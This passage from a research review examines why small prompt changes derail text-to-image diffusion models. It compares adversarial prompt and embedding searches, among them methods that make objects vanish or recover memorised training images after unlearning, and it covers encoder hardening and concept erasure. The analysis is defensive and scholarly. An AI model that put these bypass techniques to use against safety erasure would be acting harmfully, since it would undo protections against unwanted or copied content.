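An empty prompt doesn't contradict the picture, so removing the text late is a mild test. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues instead replaced one prompt with another during denoising. For example, they began with "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at various points. They then used a vision-language model to check whether the person in the final picture was old. They repeated this for about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, with several seeds each.

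Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added to the prompt early in denoising. Age and gender could be added around the middle, and accessories later still. On a time scale from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture, switching the prompt at 0.46 still added an accessory half the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The same success rate required switching by 0.41 in XL and by 0.53 in version 3.5.

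The rule that shapes come first and details later therefore doesn't apply to everything that seems like a detail. Colour and style often affect the whole picture, and the model sets them early, but it sets fine texture late. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that the first part of denoising controls the layout, the second the shapes of objects and the last their texture.

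The scene also affected when an object had to enter the prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, a horse in a living room had to enter earlier than a cat. Sammani and colleagues found the same with other unusual combinations, such as hospital scrubs on a street. These are selected examples, but they suggest that an object that doesn't suit the scene needs to influence the layout from near the start.

A perturbed prompt meets this condition because the added characters are present from the first step, so they can influence the picture while the object against the brick wall is still undetermined. A simple test of whether the perturbation works through the layout would be to add the characters only after about step 20. If the early steps are decisive, the bicycle should remain.

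An early mistake can also persist when the prompt is correct. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) gives the example of a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. The first steps produce a night scene with a moon, presumably because wolves and bats usually appear in such scenes, and the later steps don't correct it. When the prompt named a dog and a bird for the first steps and the wolf and bat after that, the model drew the wolf and bat at midday, so the later steps could evidently change the animals but not the time of day.

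### Three patterns in failed prompts

The early choice of layout also features in one of the first systematic studies of prompt sensitivity. In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for changed prompts that still named the original object but no longer produced a recognisable picture of it. Their search used gradients from a CLIP classifier applied to the generated pictures, and two further loss terms kept the text fluent and close in meaning to the original.

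They tested 1,000 object categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each short prompt was "A photo of" followed by the category. ChatGPT wrote the long prompts, which described the object in up to 77 tokens. The search could add words or replace any word except the object's name. For comparison, they also changed words at random.

| Prompts | Choice of words | Success rate | Similarity to the original prompt |
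|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | Search | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | Search | 81.2% | 0.84 |

The 91.1% is less impressive given the 79.2% for random words. Adding a second object to a four-word prompt often hides the first or makes the picture hard to classify, so a search has little room to do better than random words. The gap is much larger for long prompts, but the random changes to those prompts were also smaller (similarity of 0.94), so part of the gap may come from the size of the changes rather than the choice of words.

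The classifier also makes mistakes. Depending on the version of CLIP, it failed to recognise the object in 16% to 23% of the pictures from unchanged short prompts. Du and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with three classifiers and counted a success only if none of them recognised the object. They report that the success rate stayed at 91.1% for short prompts and rose to 81.8% for long ones. A stricter test can't raise the success rate on the same pictures, so the figure for long prompts is either wrong or comes from different pictures.

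Du and colleagues sorted the successful changes into three main patterns.

In a long description of a mountain, changing "peak" to "peafowl" replaced the mountain in the picture with a peafowl. To rule out an effect of the surrounding words, the researchers encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately, then gave the denoising network both embeddings, joined end to end. The picture still showed almost nothing of the mountain. Neither noun could have altered the other's vectors in the text encoder, so the peafowl must have displaced the mountain inside the denoising network.

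Du and colleagues attribute this to speed. At each step, they compared the unfinished picture with the final one using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and defined the speed as

v(t) = [s(t) − s(t + 1)] / Δt, with s(t) = SSIM(xₜ, x₀).

Here xₜ is the picture at step t, where t counts down to 0, and Δt is one step. The peafowl approached its final form faster than the mountain did. The researchers propose that the faster object takes over the outline and leaves no place for the slower one, which is consistent with the layout being chosen early.

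Their larger test is weaker evidence for the explanation. They measured the speed for 1,000 pictures of different categories and found that it varied widely, but they don't report how often the faster of two objects won. SSIM also covers the whole picture, so an object on a plain background might score as fast because the background settles early. A convincing test would measure the speeds of many pairs beforehand and use them to predict which object wins.

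**Similar outlines.** When two objects have roughly the same shape, the model may combine them. Given a prompt for a silver salmon and a feather, it drew a feather with the outline of a salmon. Du and colleagues tested this by drawing a salmon for about eight of the 50 steps and then switching to a prompt for a feather. The result closely resembled the combined picture. When they switched to a prompt for a magician instead, no magician appeared. They show several other pairs of objects that could take on each other's outlines, including a rhinoceros and an armadillo.

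The prompt switch is good evidence that a later prompt can fill in an outline from an earlier one, but not that similar outlines predict which objects combine. Du and colleagues define a similarity threshold but don't report its value or how many pairs of objects fit it.

Adding a word to a prompt can change which meaning of an ambiguous word the model draws. A prompt for a bat normally produced the animal. When a ball was added after it, the model drew a baseball bat, and a map of the attention to the word "bat" highlighted that object. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of three prompts and compared their CLIP vectors. The vectors for the prompt with the ball were spread over the areas of both the animal and the baseball bat.

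"Ball" comes after "bat", so the causal mask prevents it from changing the vector at "bat". The same vector therefore contributed to an animal in one picture and to a piece of sports equipment in the other. The vectors at later positions must have moved the picture towards baseball, and the image regions with the wooden bat then matched the unchanged key for "bat".

The supplement to the paper adds a fourth pattern, that the effect depends on the position of the changed word. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" near the beginning with a new word produced a different object, but replacing "Dutch" near the end with the same word did not. The causal mask could explain this example, since an early replacement changes more vectors. But for other objects the opposite happened, so the mask can't be the only cause.

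### Heads that respond to particular concepts

A shifted vector also has different effects in different heads. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, looked for heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that respond to particular kinds of content. They chose 34 visual concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns, with ten words for each. While the model drew 2,100 pictures, they checked at every step which concept's word best matched the image queries in each of the 128 heads. They measured a head's relevance to a concept by how often that concept was the best match.

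To test these scores, the researchers multiplied the weights that a head gave to the words of the prompt by −2. In a picture of a copper object, the look of copper vanished once they had changed the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper remained visible until they had changed 71. CLIP scores for nine concepts showed the same difference, with each measurement based on 30 to 150 pictures. A comparison with changing the heads in random order also supported the relevance scores. The researchers report consistent results for Stable Diffusion XL.

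This suggests that a small shift towards "copper" would act mainly through the heads for materials, while the heads for other concepts might hardly respond. Park and colleagues changed the attention weights, not the embedding, so their experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does show that the same text vector can have quite different effects depending on which heads carry it into the picture. The model often drew the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, such as the plant when the prompt meant the colour lavender. Strengthening the heads for the intended concept and weakening those for the wrong one reduced the rate of these errors from 63.0% to 15.9% without changing the prompt.

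*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a case much like the bat. Given a prompt for a mouse and other office objects on a desk, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both the animal and the computer device. Attention to the word "mouse" fell on the animal in the 30 heads most relevant to animals, and on the device in the 30 most relevant to electronics. The causal mask again keeps the office words from affecting the vector at "mouse", so a single vector supplied both meanings to different heads.

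Beyond this one example, the researchers measured how well the heads locate animals in 100 pictures by comparing the attention maps with outlines from a separate segmentation model. The overlap was 0.78 for the 30 most relevant heads, 0.62 for the 30 least relevant and 0.75 for all heads together. The small gain over using all heads suggests that the heads are only partly specialised.

### Joint attention in newer models

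Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX no longer read a fixed table of text vectors in every layer. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, describe their joint attention as

(oₓ, oₚ) = softmax(Q Kᵀ) V,

where Q, K and V contain rows for both the image regions and the positions in the prompt. The outputs oₓ update the image and the outputs oₚ update the text vectors. A shift in one text vector therefore still changes a key and a value in the first layer, but it also changes a query. That query determines what the text position takes from the image and from the other words, and the next layer computes new keys and values from the result. The shift can grow, fade or spread to other words on the way through the network. Image regions also compete with the text for weight in the same softmax, so the two-word example no longer describes the whole contest.

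Helbling and colleagues show how much the text vectors gain from the image. They added vectors for concepts such as "dragon" to FLUX. These vectors could take information from the image without influencing it. The researchers used the updated vectors to locate objects in 4,276 real photographs. The overlap with the correct outlines was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for FLUX's ordinary attention weights between text and image. When the added vectors could exchange information only with one another, the overlap fell to 34.9%. In these models, attention weights are an incomplete guide to what a word contributes.

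The experiment did not perturb any prompts, so it doesn't show whether joint attention makes a model more or less sensitive. The prompt switches by Sammani and colleagues suggest that the sensitive period is at least shorter in models with joint attention. Most concepts became fixed earlier and more abruptly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. PixArt-alpha behaved more like the older models even though it is a transformer, so the transformer design alone doesn't explain the difference. Joint attention might explain it, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also share a newer training method, rectified flow, which teaches the network to follow straighter paths from noise to image.

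## Does the weakness lie in the text encoder or in the denoising network?

A change to the typed prompt passes through both the text encoder and the denoising network before it affects the picture, and researchers disagree about which of the two is too sensitive to it. Zhuang and colleagues, who made the bicycle disappear, attributed the problem to the text encoder. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) claimed to have found perturbations that act on the diffusion process instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of perturbation directly.

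The overall sensitivity is a product of two factors:

picture change / text change = (embedding change / text change) × (picture change / embedding change).

The first factor belongs to the text encoder and the second to the denoising network. A large factor is a weakness only if it exceeds what the change in meaning justifies. For example, "cat" and "car" differ by one letter, but that letter should change both the embedding and the picture.

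If the weakness lies in the text encoder, the perturbed prompt embedding should already resemble the embedding of a prompt for the new object, and the denoising network draws what it receives. CLIP's text similarity should then place the perturbed prompt nearer to the new object than to the old one. If the weakness lies in the denoising network, the picture can change while CLIP still places the perturbed prompt near the old object.

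The second result would not fully rule out a weakness in the encoder, however, because CLIP compares only the summary vectors. A perturbation could leave the summary vector nearly unchanged and still alter the vectors at other positions, which the denoising network also uses.

### A cat that becomes a car

SAGE, Liu and colleagues' search method, adds a single vector to a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" and adjusts the vector until the model draws something else. Several image classifiers score the pictures, and the search uses the gradient of that score to improve the vector. If the aim is a particular new object, the score also rewards pictures that show it. The score does not reward a changed prompt for staying close to the original.

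In one example, apparently from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the added vector made the model draw a car every time, whereas typing "car" after the original prompt tends to make it draw both a cat and a car. Yet the prompt with the added vector had a CLIP similarity of 0.742 to "a photo of a cat" and only 0.546 to "a photo of a car". Liu and colleagues infer from these similarities that their perturbation acts on the diffusion process.

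We can't call these similarities high without knowing how far an ordinary added word moves the same prompt. A cosine of 0.742 is an angle of 42°, so the added vector moved the text embedding a long way, though not to the car. The average similarity to the original prompt over all successful searches on version 2.1 was even lower, at 0.698.

Where the vector enters the model also matters. Liu and colleagues call it a token embedding, but they use that term for the text encoder's output, and their pseudocode for a related search joins the new vectors to the already encoded prompt. If this vector also enters after encoding, the text encoder never processes it, and the car must result from how the denoising network responds to it.

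The reported similarities don't fit the reading that the vector was added after the encoder. Such a vector can't alter the output at the end token, so CLIP's ordinary similarity to the original prompt would be exactly 1. Comparing all 77 vectors would give about 0.99, because 76 of them would be unchanged. A value of 0.742 would make sense if the vector was added at the encoder's input and affected the later positions, or if Liu and colleagues compared the texts in some other way. They also report an average CLIP similarity of 0.610 for DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 text encoder. CLIP can't process T5's vectors, so they must have used a different comparison for that model at least.

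Whether the vector counts as large also depends on where it enters the model. SAGE keeps each number in the vector between −2.5 and 2.5. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) measured a length of about 250 for the complete prompt embeddings of ordinary captions in version 1.4, or a typical size of about 1 for each of the 59,136 numbers. A limit of 2.5 is moderate on that scale. The numbers in a token embedding at the encoder's input have a typical size of only 0.014, so the same limit there would allow values about 180 times larger than normal.

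With the published settings, the search can't reach the limit. It starts from zero and takes at most 250 steps, each changing a number by at most 0.001, so no number can exceed 0.25. That is a quarter of the typical size at the encoder's output and 18 times the typical size at its input, assuming that version 2.1 has a similar scale to version 1.4. An input vector of that length could dominate the prompt, as the overlong vectors from textual inversion do, and much of the weakness would then lie in the encoder. But if a vector at the output can replace a cat with a car despite being much shorter than its neighbours, the denoising network is very sensitive.

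Liu and colleagues show in pictures that some of the vectors worked with prompts for several different objects, and even with differently constructed sentences. They attribute this to a bias in the language representation towards the last word of the prompt, and recommend training CLIP on more detailed information. They therefore use the same experiment as evidence against both the text encoder and the denoising network.

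A bias towards the last word would have to come from the encoder, because cross-attention sums over the positions regardless of their order. Shuffling the encoder's 77 output vectors would not change the picture. So if the vector found by the search is added after the encoder, its position at the end can't explain its strong effect. A simpler explanation is that it matches the image queries strongly enough to compete with the vectors for many different nouns.

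### The same search with a T5 encoder

Liu and colleagues also ran the search on DeepFloyd, which gives a rough test of how much the text encoder matters. They used 20 common objects. A search for an added vector counted as successful if more than 80 of 100 pictures lacked the named object. A separate search added ordinary English words suggested by a language model, and its threshold was lower, at more than 10 failures in 100 pictures.

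To keep the search from merely fooling its classifiers, Liu and colleagues added one trained only on object outlines. In a smaller test on version 2.1, this raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5%. They also had people check the results, and the figures below come from those checks.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Successful searches for an added vector | 87.5% | 84.2% |
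| Successful searches for English words | 59.8% | 52.1% |
| Failed pictures, noun and verb misread | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Failed pictures, noun and adjective misread | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Failed pictures, subject and object confused | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Failed pictures, one visually striking word | 73.3% | 38.6% |
| Failed pictures, particular actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |

The lower five rows show how often the two models failed on typical examples of each kind of mistake. For "a cat drawing a flower", version 2.1 consistently produced a drawing of a cat and a flower. DeepFloyd made this kind of mistake much less often, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its text encoder being better at representing how words relate.

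The comparison probably overstates DeepFloyd's advantage. Liu and colleagues present these prompts mainly as ones that version 2.1 fails to understand. If they found the prompts by searching on 2.1, they selected for that model's weaknesses, and almost any other model would do better. When they searched for English words on each model separately, the success rates were much closer, at 59.8% and 52.1%. DeepFloyd also has a different denoising network, so even a fair comparison of the two models would not isolate the effect of the encoder.

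The success rates for added vectors are nearly equal. This would be expected if the T5 encoder processes sentences better but doesn't protect the denoising network from a vector added directly to its input. It would also be expected if the search were strong enough to break any model. Randomly chosen vectors never succeeded, so success depends on which vector is added.

Prompts about actions separate the encoder's errors from the denoising network's more clearly. Changing "and" to "fighting" in a prompt for a cat and a fish left 97% of the pictures from version 2.1 without a cat, because the model drew the species called fighting fish. Neither DeepFloyd nor Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a different CLIP encoder from version 2.1, made this mistake. When DeepFloyd drew prompts about difficult actions, 33.2% of its pictures contained all the objects, but some looked strange or distorted. Liu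 and colleagues conclude that the encoder had captured the meaning of such a prompt but the denoising network couldn't draw the scene.

SAGE can also search for failures by changing only the starting noise. In version 2.1, 80.7% of these searches found noise that led to a genuine failure, and most of that noise still passed statistical tests for ordinary random noise. Some of it produced a background that suited the requested object but not the object itself. The prompt embedding is the same for the good and bad pictures, so the encoder can't account for the difference. It could still contribute to the failures, because when an embedding lies close to the boundary between two concepts, the noise determines the outcome.

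Failures of this kind also happen without a search. Liu and colleagues generated pictures of five fragile categories, including umbrellas and unicycles, from the simplest possible prompt and random noise. Version 1.5 drew an irrelevant picture in 9.2% of cases and version 2.1 in 2.7%. Other regions of the starting noise produced distorted pictures even when the researchers changed the prompt. Those distortions are hard to attribute to the text encoder, but they are a different fault from one object replacing another after a small change of wording.

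### Text change and picture change

Gao and colleagues tested prompts containing mistakes that people actually make, such as typing errors, look-alike characters and spellings that sound like the intended word. They searched for mistakes that harmed the output of a Stable Diffusion model that uses CLIP's text encoder. They made an average of two to three character edits per prompt, and human judges found that the pictures fitted the original text clearly less well in 77% to 84% of cases, depending on the collection of prompts.

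To find out which network the mistakes affected, Gao and colleagues compared several searches on 50 prompts written by ChatGPT and 50 photograph captions. One search, which they describe as attacking only the CLIP encoder, considered only the text and moved its CLIP vector as far as possible from the original. Another, which they describe as attacking only the diffusion process, looked for altered texts that stayed close to the original in CLIP's space but led to pictures that no longer matched the original text.

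They altered between 0% and 80% of the words and calculated two average scores at each level:

S_T = 100 · cos(original text, altered text),

S_I = 100 · cos(original text, pictures from the altered text).

They then plotted one score against the other and fitted a line. Its slope,

b = change in S_I / change in S_T,

is the loss of fit in the pictures for each point of similarity that the text loses. For typing errors in the ChatGPT prompts, the slope was 0.21 for the search aimed at CLIP and 0.46 for the one aimed at the diffusion process. If the text similarity fell by 10 points, the pictures' score therefore fell by 2.1 points in the first case and by 4.6 in the second. The searches that Gao and colleagues normally used had slopes between these two, and they conclude that their method affects both networks.

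They write that the search aimed at CLIP had the steepest line, but they give it the lowest slope. They also put the largest difference between the two searches at 0.15, although 0.46 and 0.21 differ by 0.25. The example and the conclusion agree on the direction of the difference, so the sentence about the steepest line is probably a slip, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The two slopes would probably differ in this direction whatever the cause of the sensitivity, so even a reliable difference would not show that the diffusion process is at fault. The second search selects altered texts that stay similar while their pictures change, which is what a high slope measures. The first search selects texts that change a lot, regardless of the pictures.

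A floor in the picture score could also produce the difference. Suppose that the score falls from 27 to 17 as the text similarity falls from 100 to 75, and then stays at 17 because even an unrelated picture gets some score. A line fitted to the results of a search that stops at a text similarity of 75 has a slope of 0.40. If the search continues to 50, the picture score falls no further, and the slope of the fitted line drops to about 0.20. The search aimed at CLIP would then have the lower slope only because it lowers the text similarity further, even though both searches follow the same curve.

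The name of the second search is also misleading, because every altered text still passes through the text encoder, and the picture changes only if the prompt embedding does. A high slope means the picture changed more than the change in the summary vector would lead us to expect, but the extra change may come from the other vectors in the embedding, which S_T does not measure. Comparing the complete prompt embeddings would show whether the denoising network had really turned a small shift into a large change in the picture.

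The experiment does show that two typing errors can move the summary vector equally far in CLIP's space but differ considerably in their effect on the picture. A search that also checks the pictures finds the more harmful errors.

### One picture from many starting points

Kowalczuk and colleagues bypassed the text encoder and searched directly for prompt embeddings that would make the model reproduce pictures it had memorised from its training data. They worked mainly with version 1.4. Their method, DoRI, starts from an embedding and repeatedly adjusts all 59,136 of its numbers to help the denoising network recover the picture from noisy copies. They counted a result as a reproduction if its SSCD score was above 0.7, a stricter threshold than the 0.5 that Kim and No used for the same measure of copying.

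In one experiment, 100 embeddings started as different sets of random numbers. After 50 adjustments, all 100 reproduced the same memorised picture. Starting from the embeddings of 100 ordinary prompts unrelated to the picture gave a similar result.

The successful embeddings were far apart. Random numbers of this kind give an embedding with a length of about √59,136 ≈ 243, almost the same as the length of a real prompt embedding, and two such starting points are typically 243 × √2 ≈ 344 apart. After the adjustments, the average distance was even larger, so two embeddings that produce the same picture can be further apart than the length of either one.

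Kowalczuk and colleagues report that almost every embedding nevertheless stayed close to its starting point. The settings alone don't guarantee this, because 50 steps of roughly 0.1 per number could move an embedding by up to about 1,200. "Close" is best read as a small distance compared with the large distances between the starting points.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly how short the distance can be. They first used an existing method, NeMo, to switch off parts of the denoising network that seemed responsible for memorisation. This cut the share of memorised pictures that the original captions reproduced from 98% to 20%. A single adjustment to the captions' embeddings raised it to 73%. The first step of the update rule changes each number in an embedding by about 0.1, so the whole embedding moves by about 0.1 × 243 ≈ 24, or a tenth of its length.

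### Ordinary pictures are harder to reach

An adjustable embedding might be able to produce any picture, whether or not the model had memorised it. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with 100 ordinary photographs, and after 1,000 steps all of them scored above 0.7. This is less surprising given that the search can adjust 59,136 values to produce a compressed image of only 16,384. We therefore learn very little about the model from finding an embedding that produces a certain picture.

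Memorised pictures needed about ten steps. Pictures that the model had drawn from ordinary prompts needed about 200, even though an embedding that produced them was known to exist, and the photographs needed about 500. Within the 50-step limit used in the main experiments, at most 2% of the photographs passed the threshold.

The photographs also required unusual embeddings, whose length increased sharply during the search. Across 400,000 ordinary captions, the length was about 250, with a standard deviation of only 2. When the researchers searched for texts with extreme lengths, they found a range of 220 to 280. They then capped the length at 280, and the search for photographs still succeeded but needed 2,000 steps. With a cap of 220, it needed 10,000 steps, while memorised pictures still took only 50.

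These controls support a real difference between memorised pictures and others. The denoising network is easily pushed into reproducing a few pictures it has memorised, but getting it to reproduce an arbitrary photograph takes a long search. The step counts don't show how easily a changed prompt can turn a cat into a car, because drawing some car is much easier than copying one photograph of a car.

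### What a region for a concept might look like

The embeddings that trigger a memorised picture are not confined to a small region around its caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude this from 100 such embeddings, which are scattered across the embedding space.

The conclusion depends on what "local" means. Suppose the model draws a certain picture whenever the embedding's component in one particular direction exceeds 10. A random starting point has a component of around 0 in that direction, so a step of about 10 is enough to trigger the picture. That step turns an embedding of length 243 by less than 2.5°. The 100 starting points could all move this way and stay about 344 apart. The region that produces the picture would then be half of the entire space, within easy reach of almost any prompt, but a single direction would describe it completely.

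If this simple model were correct, all the successful embeddings would have moved in nearly the same direction. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the distances between these embeddings grew. Equal movements would have left the distances unchanged, so the movements must have differed. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with the picture, because each step uses new random noise and the update rule can turn even a tiny gradient into a full-sized step. Subtracting each starting embedding from its final embedding and comparing the results would show how much the movements had in common.

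The different embeddings also led to different activations inside the denoising network. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations at the first denoising step for 100 embeddings that all produced the same picture. These activations differed about as much as those for captions of different memorised pictures, so the network can evidently produce the same picture through different internal activity.

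This helps to explain why blocking one route to a picture leaves the picture in the model. Wanda, a second method for switching off weights, stopped every original caption in version 1.4 from reproducing its picture, but adjusted embeddings still reproduced 73% of the pictures. After NeMo, they reproduced 99%. In version 2.0, based on 32 pictures, the figures were 53% after Wanda and 100% after NeMo. Embeddings could also still reproduce nearly all the memorised pictures after the use of methods designed to erase whole concepts, which suggests that an erased concept can survive in the model when its name no longer produces it.

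Training the whole denoising network on many of these embeddings worked better. The network learned to produce similar but different pictures from them, and the share of memorised pictures that adjusted embeddings could reproduce in version 1.4 fell to 2%. A longer search, with 100 steps from random starting points, still reproduced 29%, compared with 8% for ordinary photographs after 100 steps from their captions. But the training did not change the text encoder, so changing the denoising network alone can remove much of this particular weakness.

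### Weighing the two positions

The evidence that the weakness lies in the text encoder is strongest for typed prompts. Zhuang and colleagues' search changed the pictures just by moving the prompt's embedding in CLIP's space, and the searches for English words on version 2.1 succeeded more often when CLIP assigned the changed prompt to the new object. We would expect both results if the embedding's meaning had already changed before it reached the denoising network.

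But the encoder can't be the only cause. The peafowl still displaced the mountain when Du and colleagues encoded the two separately, and some of the English-word prompts that CLIP assigned to the new object never produced it.

DoRI and SAGE seem to give the most direct evidence that the weakness lies in the denoising network, but their results are less relevant to typed prompts because the vectors they find may not correspond to any text. Gao and colleagues did use typed text, but their slopes depend too much on each search's objective to show which component is responsible.

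Both networks could also be working as trained, with the weakness lying in the connection between them, since developers trained them separately. The denoising network learned from the embeddings of real captions, whose lengths average about 250 with a standard deviation of 2. Kowalczuk and colleagues found texts whose embeddings have lengths of 220 and 280, which are 15 standard deviations from the average. The encoder can evidently turn unusual strings into embeddings unlike almost any in the denoising network's training data, so that network had little chance to learn a sensible response to them. The lengths are only suggestive, since nobody has shown that the strings that remove a bicycle produce embeddings of unusual length.

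This explanation doesn't cover the targeted changes with ordinary English words, which probably produce less unusual embeddings. To help tell which network is responsible for those, one could take a harmful change and a harmless rewording that move the complete prompt embedding equally far, then generate images from both with the same seeds. If the harmful change altered the picture much more, the denoising network would be especially sensitive to the direction in which that change moves the embedding. If both altered the picture equally, the weakness would be in the encoder, because it moves the embedding so far in response to a small edit.

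## Does a sturdier or different text encoder remove the weakness?

Another way to find out which network is responsible is to retrain one and leave the other unchanged. If a new text encoder restores the right picture while the denoising network stays the same, the old encoder was at least part of the cause. A failed repair proves less, because the retraining may not have gone far enough. Kim and No made a small repair on the encoder's side by replacing the padding token, and later work retrains the whole encoder.

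### Training on misspelled captions

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP's text encoder to give a misspelled caption the same vector as the correct one. Their method, LEAF, minimises

Σᵢ max ‖f₀(Sᵢ) − f(Sᵢ′)‖²,

where the maximum runs over all permitted alterations Sᵢ′ of the caption Sᵢ with d(Sᵢ, Sᵢ′) ≤ k. The original encoder is f₀, the encoder in training is f, and both return one summary vector per text. The distance d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The maximum selects the most damaging alteration, and training then reduces the damage. CLIP's own loss never compares two texts, so this supplies a requirement that was missing. Because the target is the original encoder's vector, the new encoder can replace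 the old one in Stable Diffusion without any change to the denoising network.

Trying every alteration would take too long, so LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random places in the caption, keeps the place where the space moves the vector furthest, and tries 50 random characters there. The researchers used 80,000 captions, went through them 30 times and allowed one changed character per caption.

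The researchers also allowed a change to a caption only if it reduced the number of English dictionary words in it. This rules out changes such as "bear" to "beer", which make the caption describe a different picture. Training without this rule lowered CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5% with one change allowed per caption, and to 53.3% with two. With the rule, accuracy fell only to 72.6% and 70.5%. Training that pulls the vector for "beer" towards the old vector for "bear" removes a distinction the model needs. In ten ImageNet categories that the researchers plotted, the vectors moved closer together as the unrestricted training became harsher.

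CLIP was tested on sorting news texts into four topics while a search looked for the one-character change most likely to cause a mistake. Accuracy under this search rose from 44.5% before the training to 63.2% after it. Training on one random alteration per caption, without searching for a harmful one, gave more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 54.4%. Much of CLIP's overreaction to misspellings may therefore come from a lack of training on them.

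### Partly restored pictures

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then put the hardened encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. For each COCO caption, they searched for changes of up to four characters that would move the caption's vector as far as possible. They ran the search separately for the original and hardened encoders, so each was tested on the changes that affected it most. The figures are CLIP scores between the original caption and the picture, multiplied by 100.

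| Characters changed | 1.5, original encoder | 1.5, hardened encoder | XL, original encoders | XL, hardened encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

Changing two characters lowers the score in version 1.5 by 8.54 points, and the hardened encoder recovers 2.27 of them, or about 27%. In XL, it recovers about 34%. In one example from version 1.5, two typing errors in a caption about a grizzly bear made the original model draw a footballer. Pictures made with the hardened encoder generally strayed less from the topic, so the encoder was part of the cause.

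The hardened encoder helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 only slightly when a single character in the prompt is changed. On Flickr30k captions with this error, it scored slightly lower than the original encoder (30.37 against 30.72), because its pictures were already a little worse when the captions had no errors (32.63 against 33.27).

The reason so much of the damage remains is less clear. After one change to a COCO caption in version 1.5, the hardened encoder's text vector had a similarity of 0.87 to the correct caption's vector, compared with 0.56 for the original encoder. Yet the drop in the picture score shrank only from 3.97 to 3.04 points. The denoising network may be reacting strongly to the remaining shift. But LEAF's loss covers only the summary vector, so the other vectors the network reads may still move a lot.

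The two encoders' similarities are also on different scales. With three characters changed, the hardened encoder had a text similarity of 0.60 and a picture score of 22.59. With one character changed, the original encoder had a lower similarity of 0.56 but a much better picture score of 27.53. If the training crowded all the text vectors together, a similarity of 0.60 would mean the texts differed more in meaning than the same number did with the original encoder.

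This also weakens Gao and colleagues' argument from slopes. Between zero and one changed character, the picture score in version 1.5 falls by 0.09 points for each point of text similarity lost with the original encoder, and by 0.23 with the hardened one. The slope more than doubles although the denoising network is the same, so we can't conclude from a steep slope that the network is the sensitive part.

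Hardening restored more of the lost accuracy in image search, which uses only the summary vector. The original ViT-L/14 model ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of COCO captions. Changing two characters in the caption lowered this to 30.7%, and hardening raised it to 40.2%, recovering about half of the loss. The comparison is loose, because the search had a different aim here and the researchers had also hardened the image encoder. But the results fit the idea that the training repaired the summary vector better than the rest of the prompt embedding.

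### Recovering a caption from its vector

Hardening also made it easier to reconstruct a text from its vector. For each of 100 captions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues adjusted random tokens until their vector resembled the caption's. With the original ViT-L/14 encoder, the resulting text contained 34.4% of the caption's words, although its vector had a similarity of 0.89 to the caption's. With the hardened encoder, it contained 46.4%, at a similarity of 0.95. Hardening the larger ViT-H/14 raised the share from 33.5% to 49.0%.

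The low share for the original encoder suggests that quite different strings can imitate a caption in CLIP's space, and a search for harmful additions relies on such strings. Hardening may leave fewer of them, or it may just make the search easier, since the final similarity also rose. The words still came out in the wrong order, and the researchers suspect that CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour is the cause. But Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers could detect word order from CLIP's text vectors, so this search may just be poor at finding it.

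Making the text encoder sturdier seems to reduce performance only slightly on correctly spelled text. With an ordinary image encoder, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.4% to 73.4% and news accuracy from 74.4% to 73.9%. For prompts without errors, picture scores fell by 0.50 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.10 in Stable Diffusion XL.

LEAF's training and tests leave out the English words that turned other objects into roosters and tractors. The researchers excluded changes to whole tokens because these often change a text's meaning. Adding a manufacturer's name, for example, does change the meaning, so an encoder whose output didn't reflect the name would represent the text less accurately.

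### Moving a concept elsewhere

Some repairs aim to remove one concept instead of making the encoder steadier in general. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduced Distorting Embedding Space, which retrains the text encoder so that prompts for the unwanted concept get vectors close to those of unrelated harmless prompts. The training also aims to keep the vectors of harmless prompts unchanged. The denoising network again stays the same.

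They also tested the method on a harmless target, the style of Van Gogh. A search for altered prompts that produce the style succeeded every time on the unmodified version 1.4 and 2% of the time after the retraining. The FID of ordinary pictures hardly changed (16.67 against 16.70).

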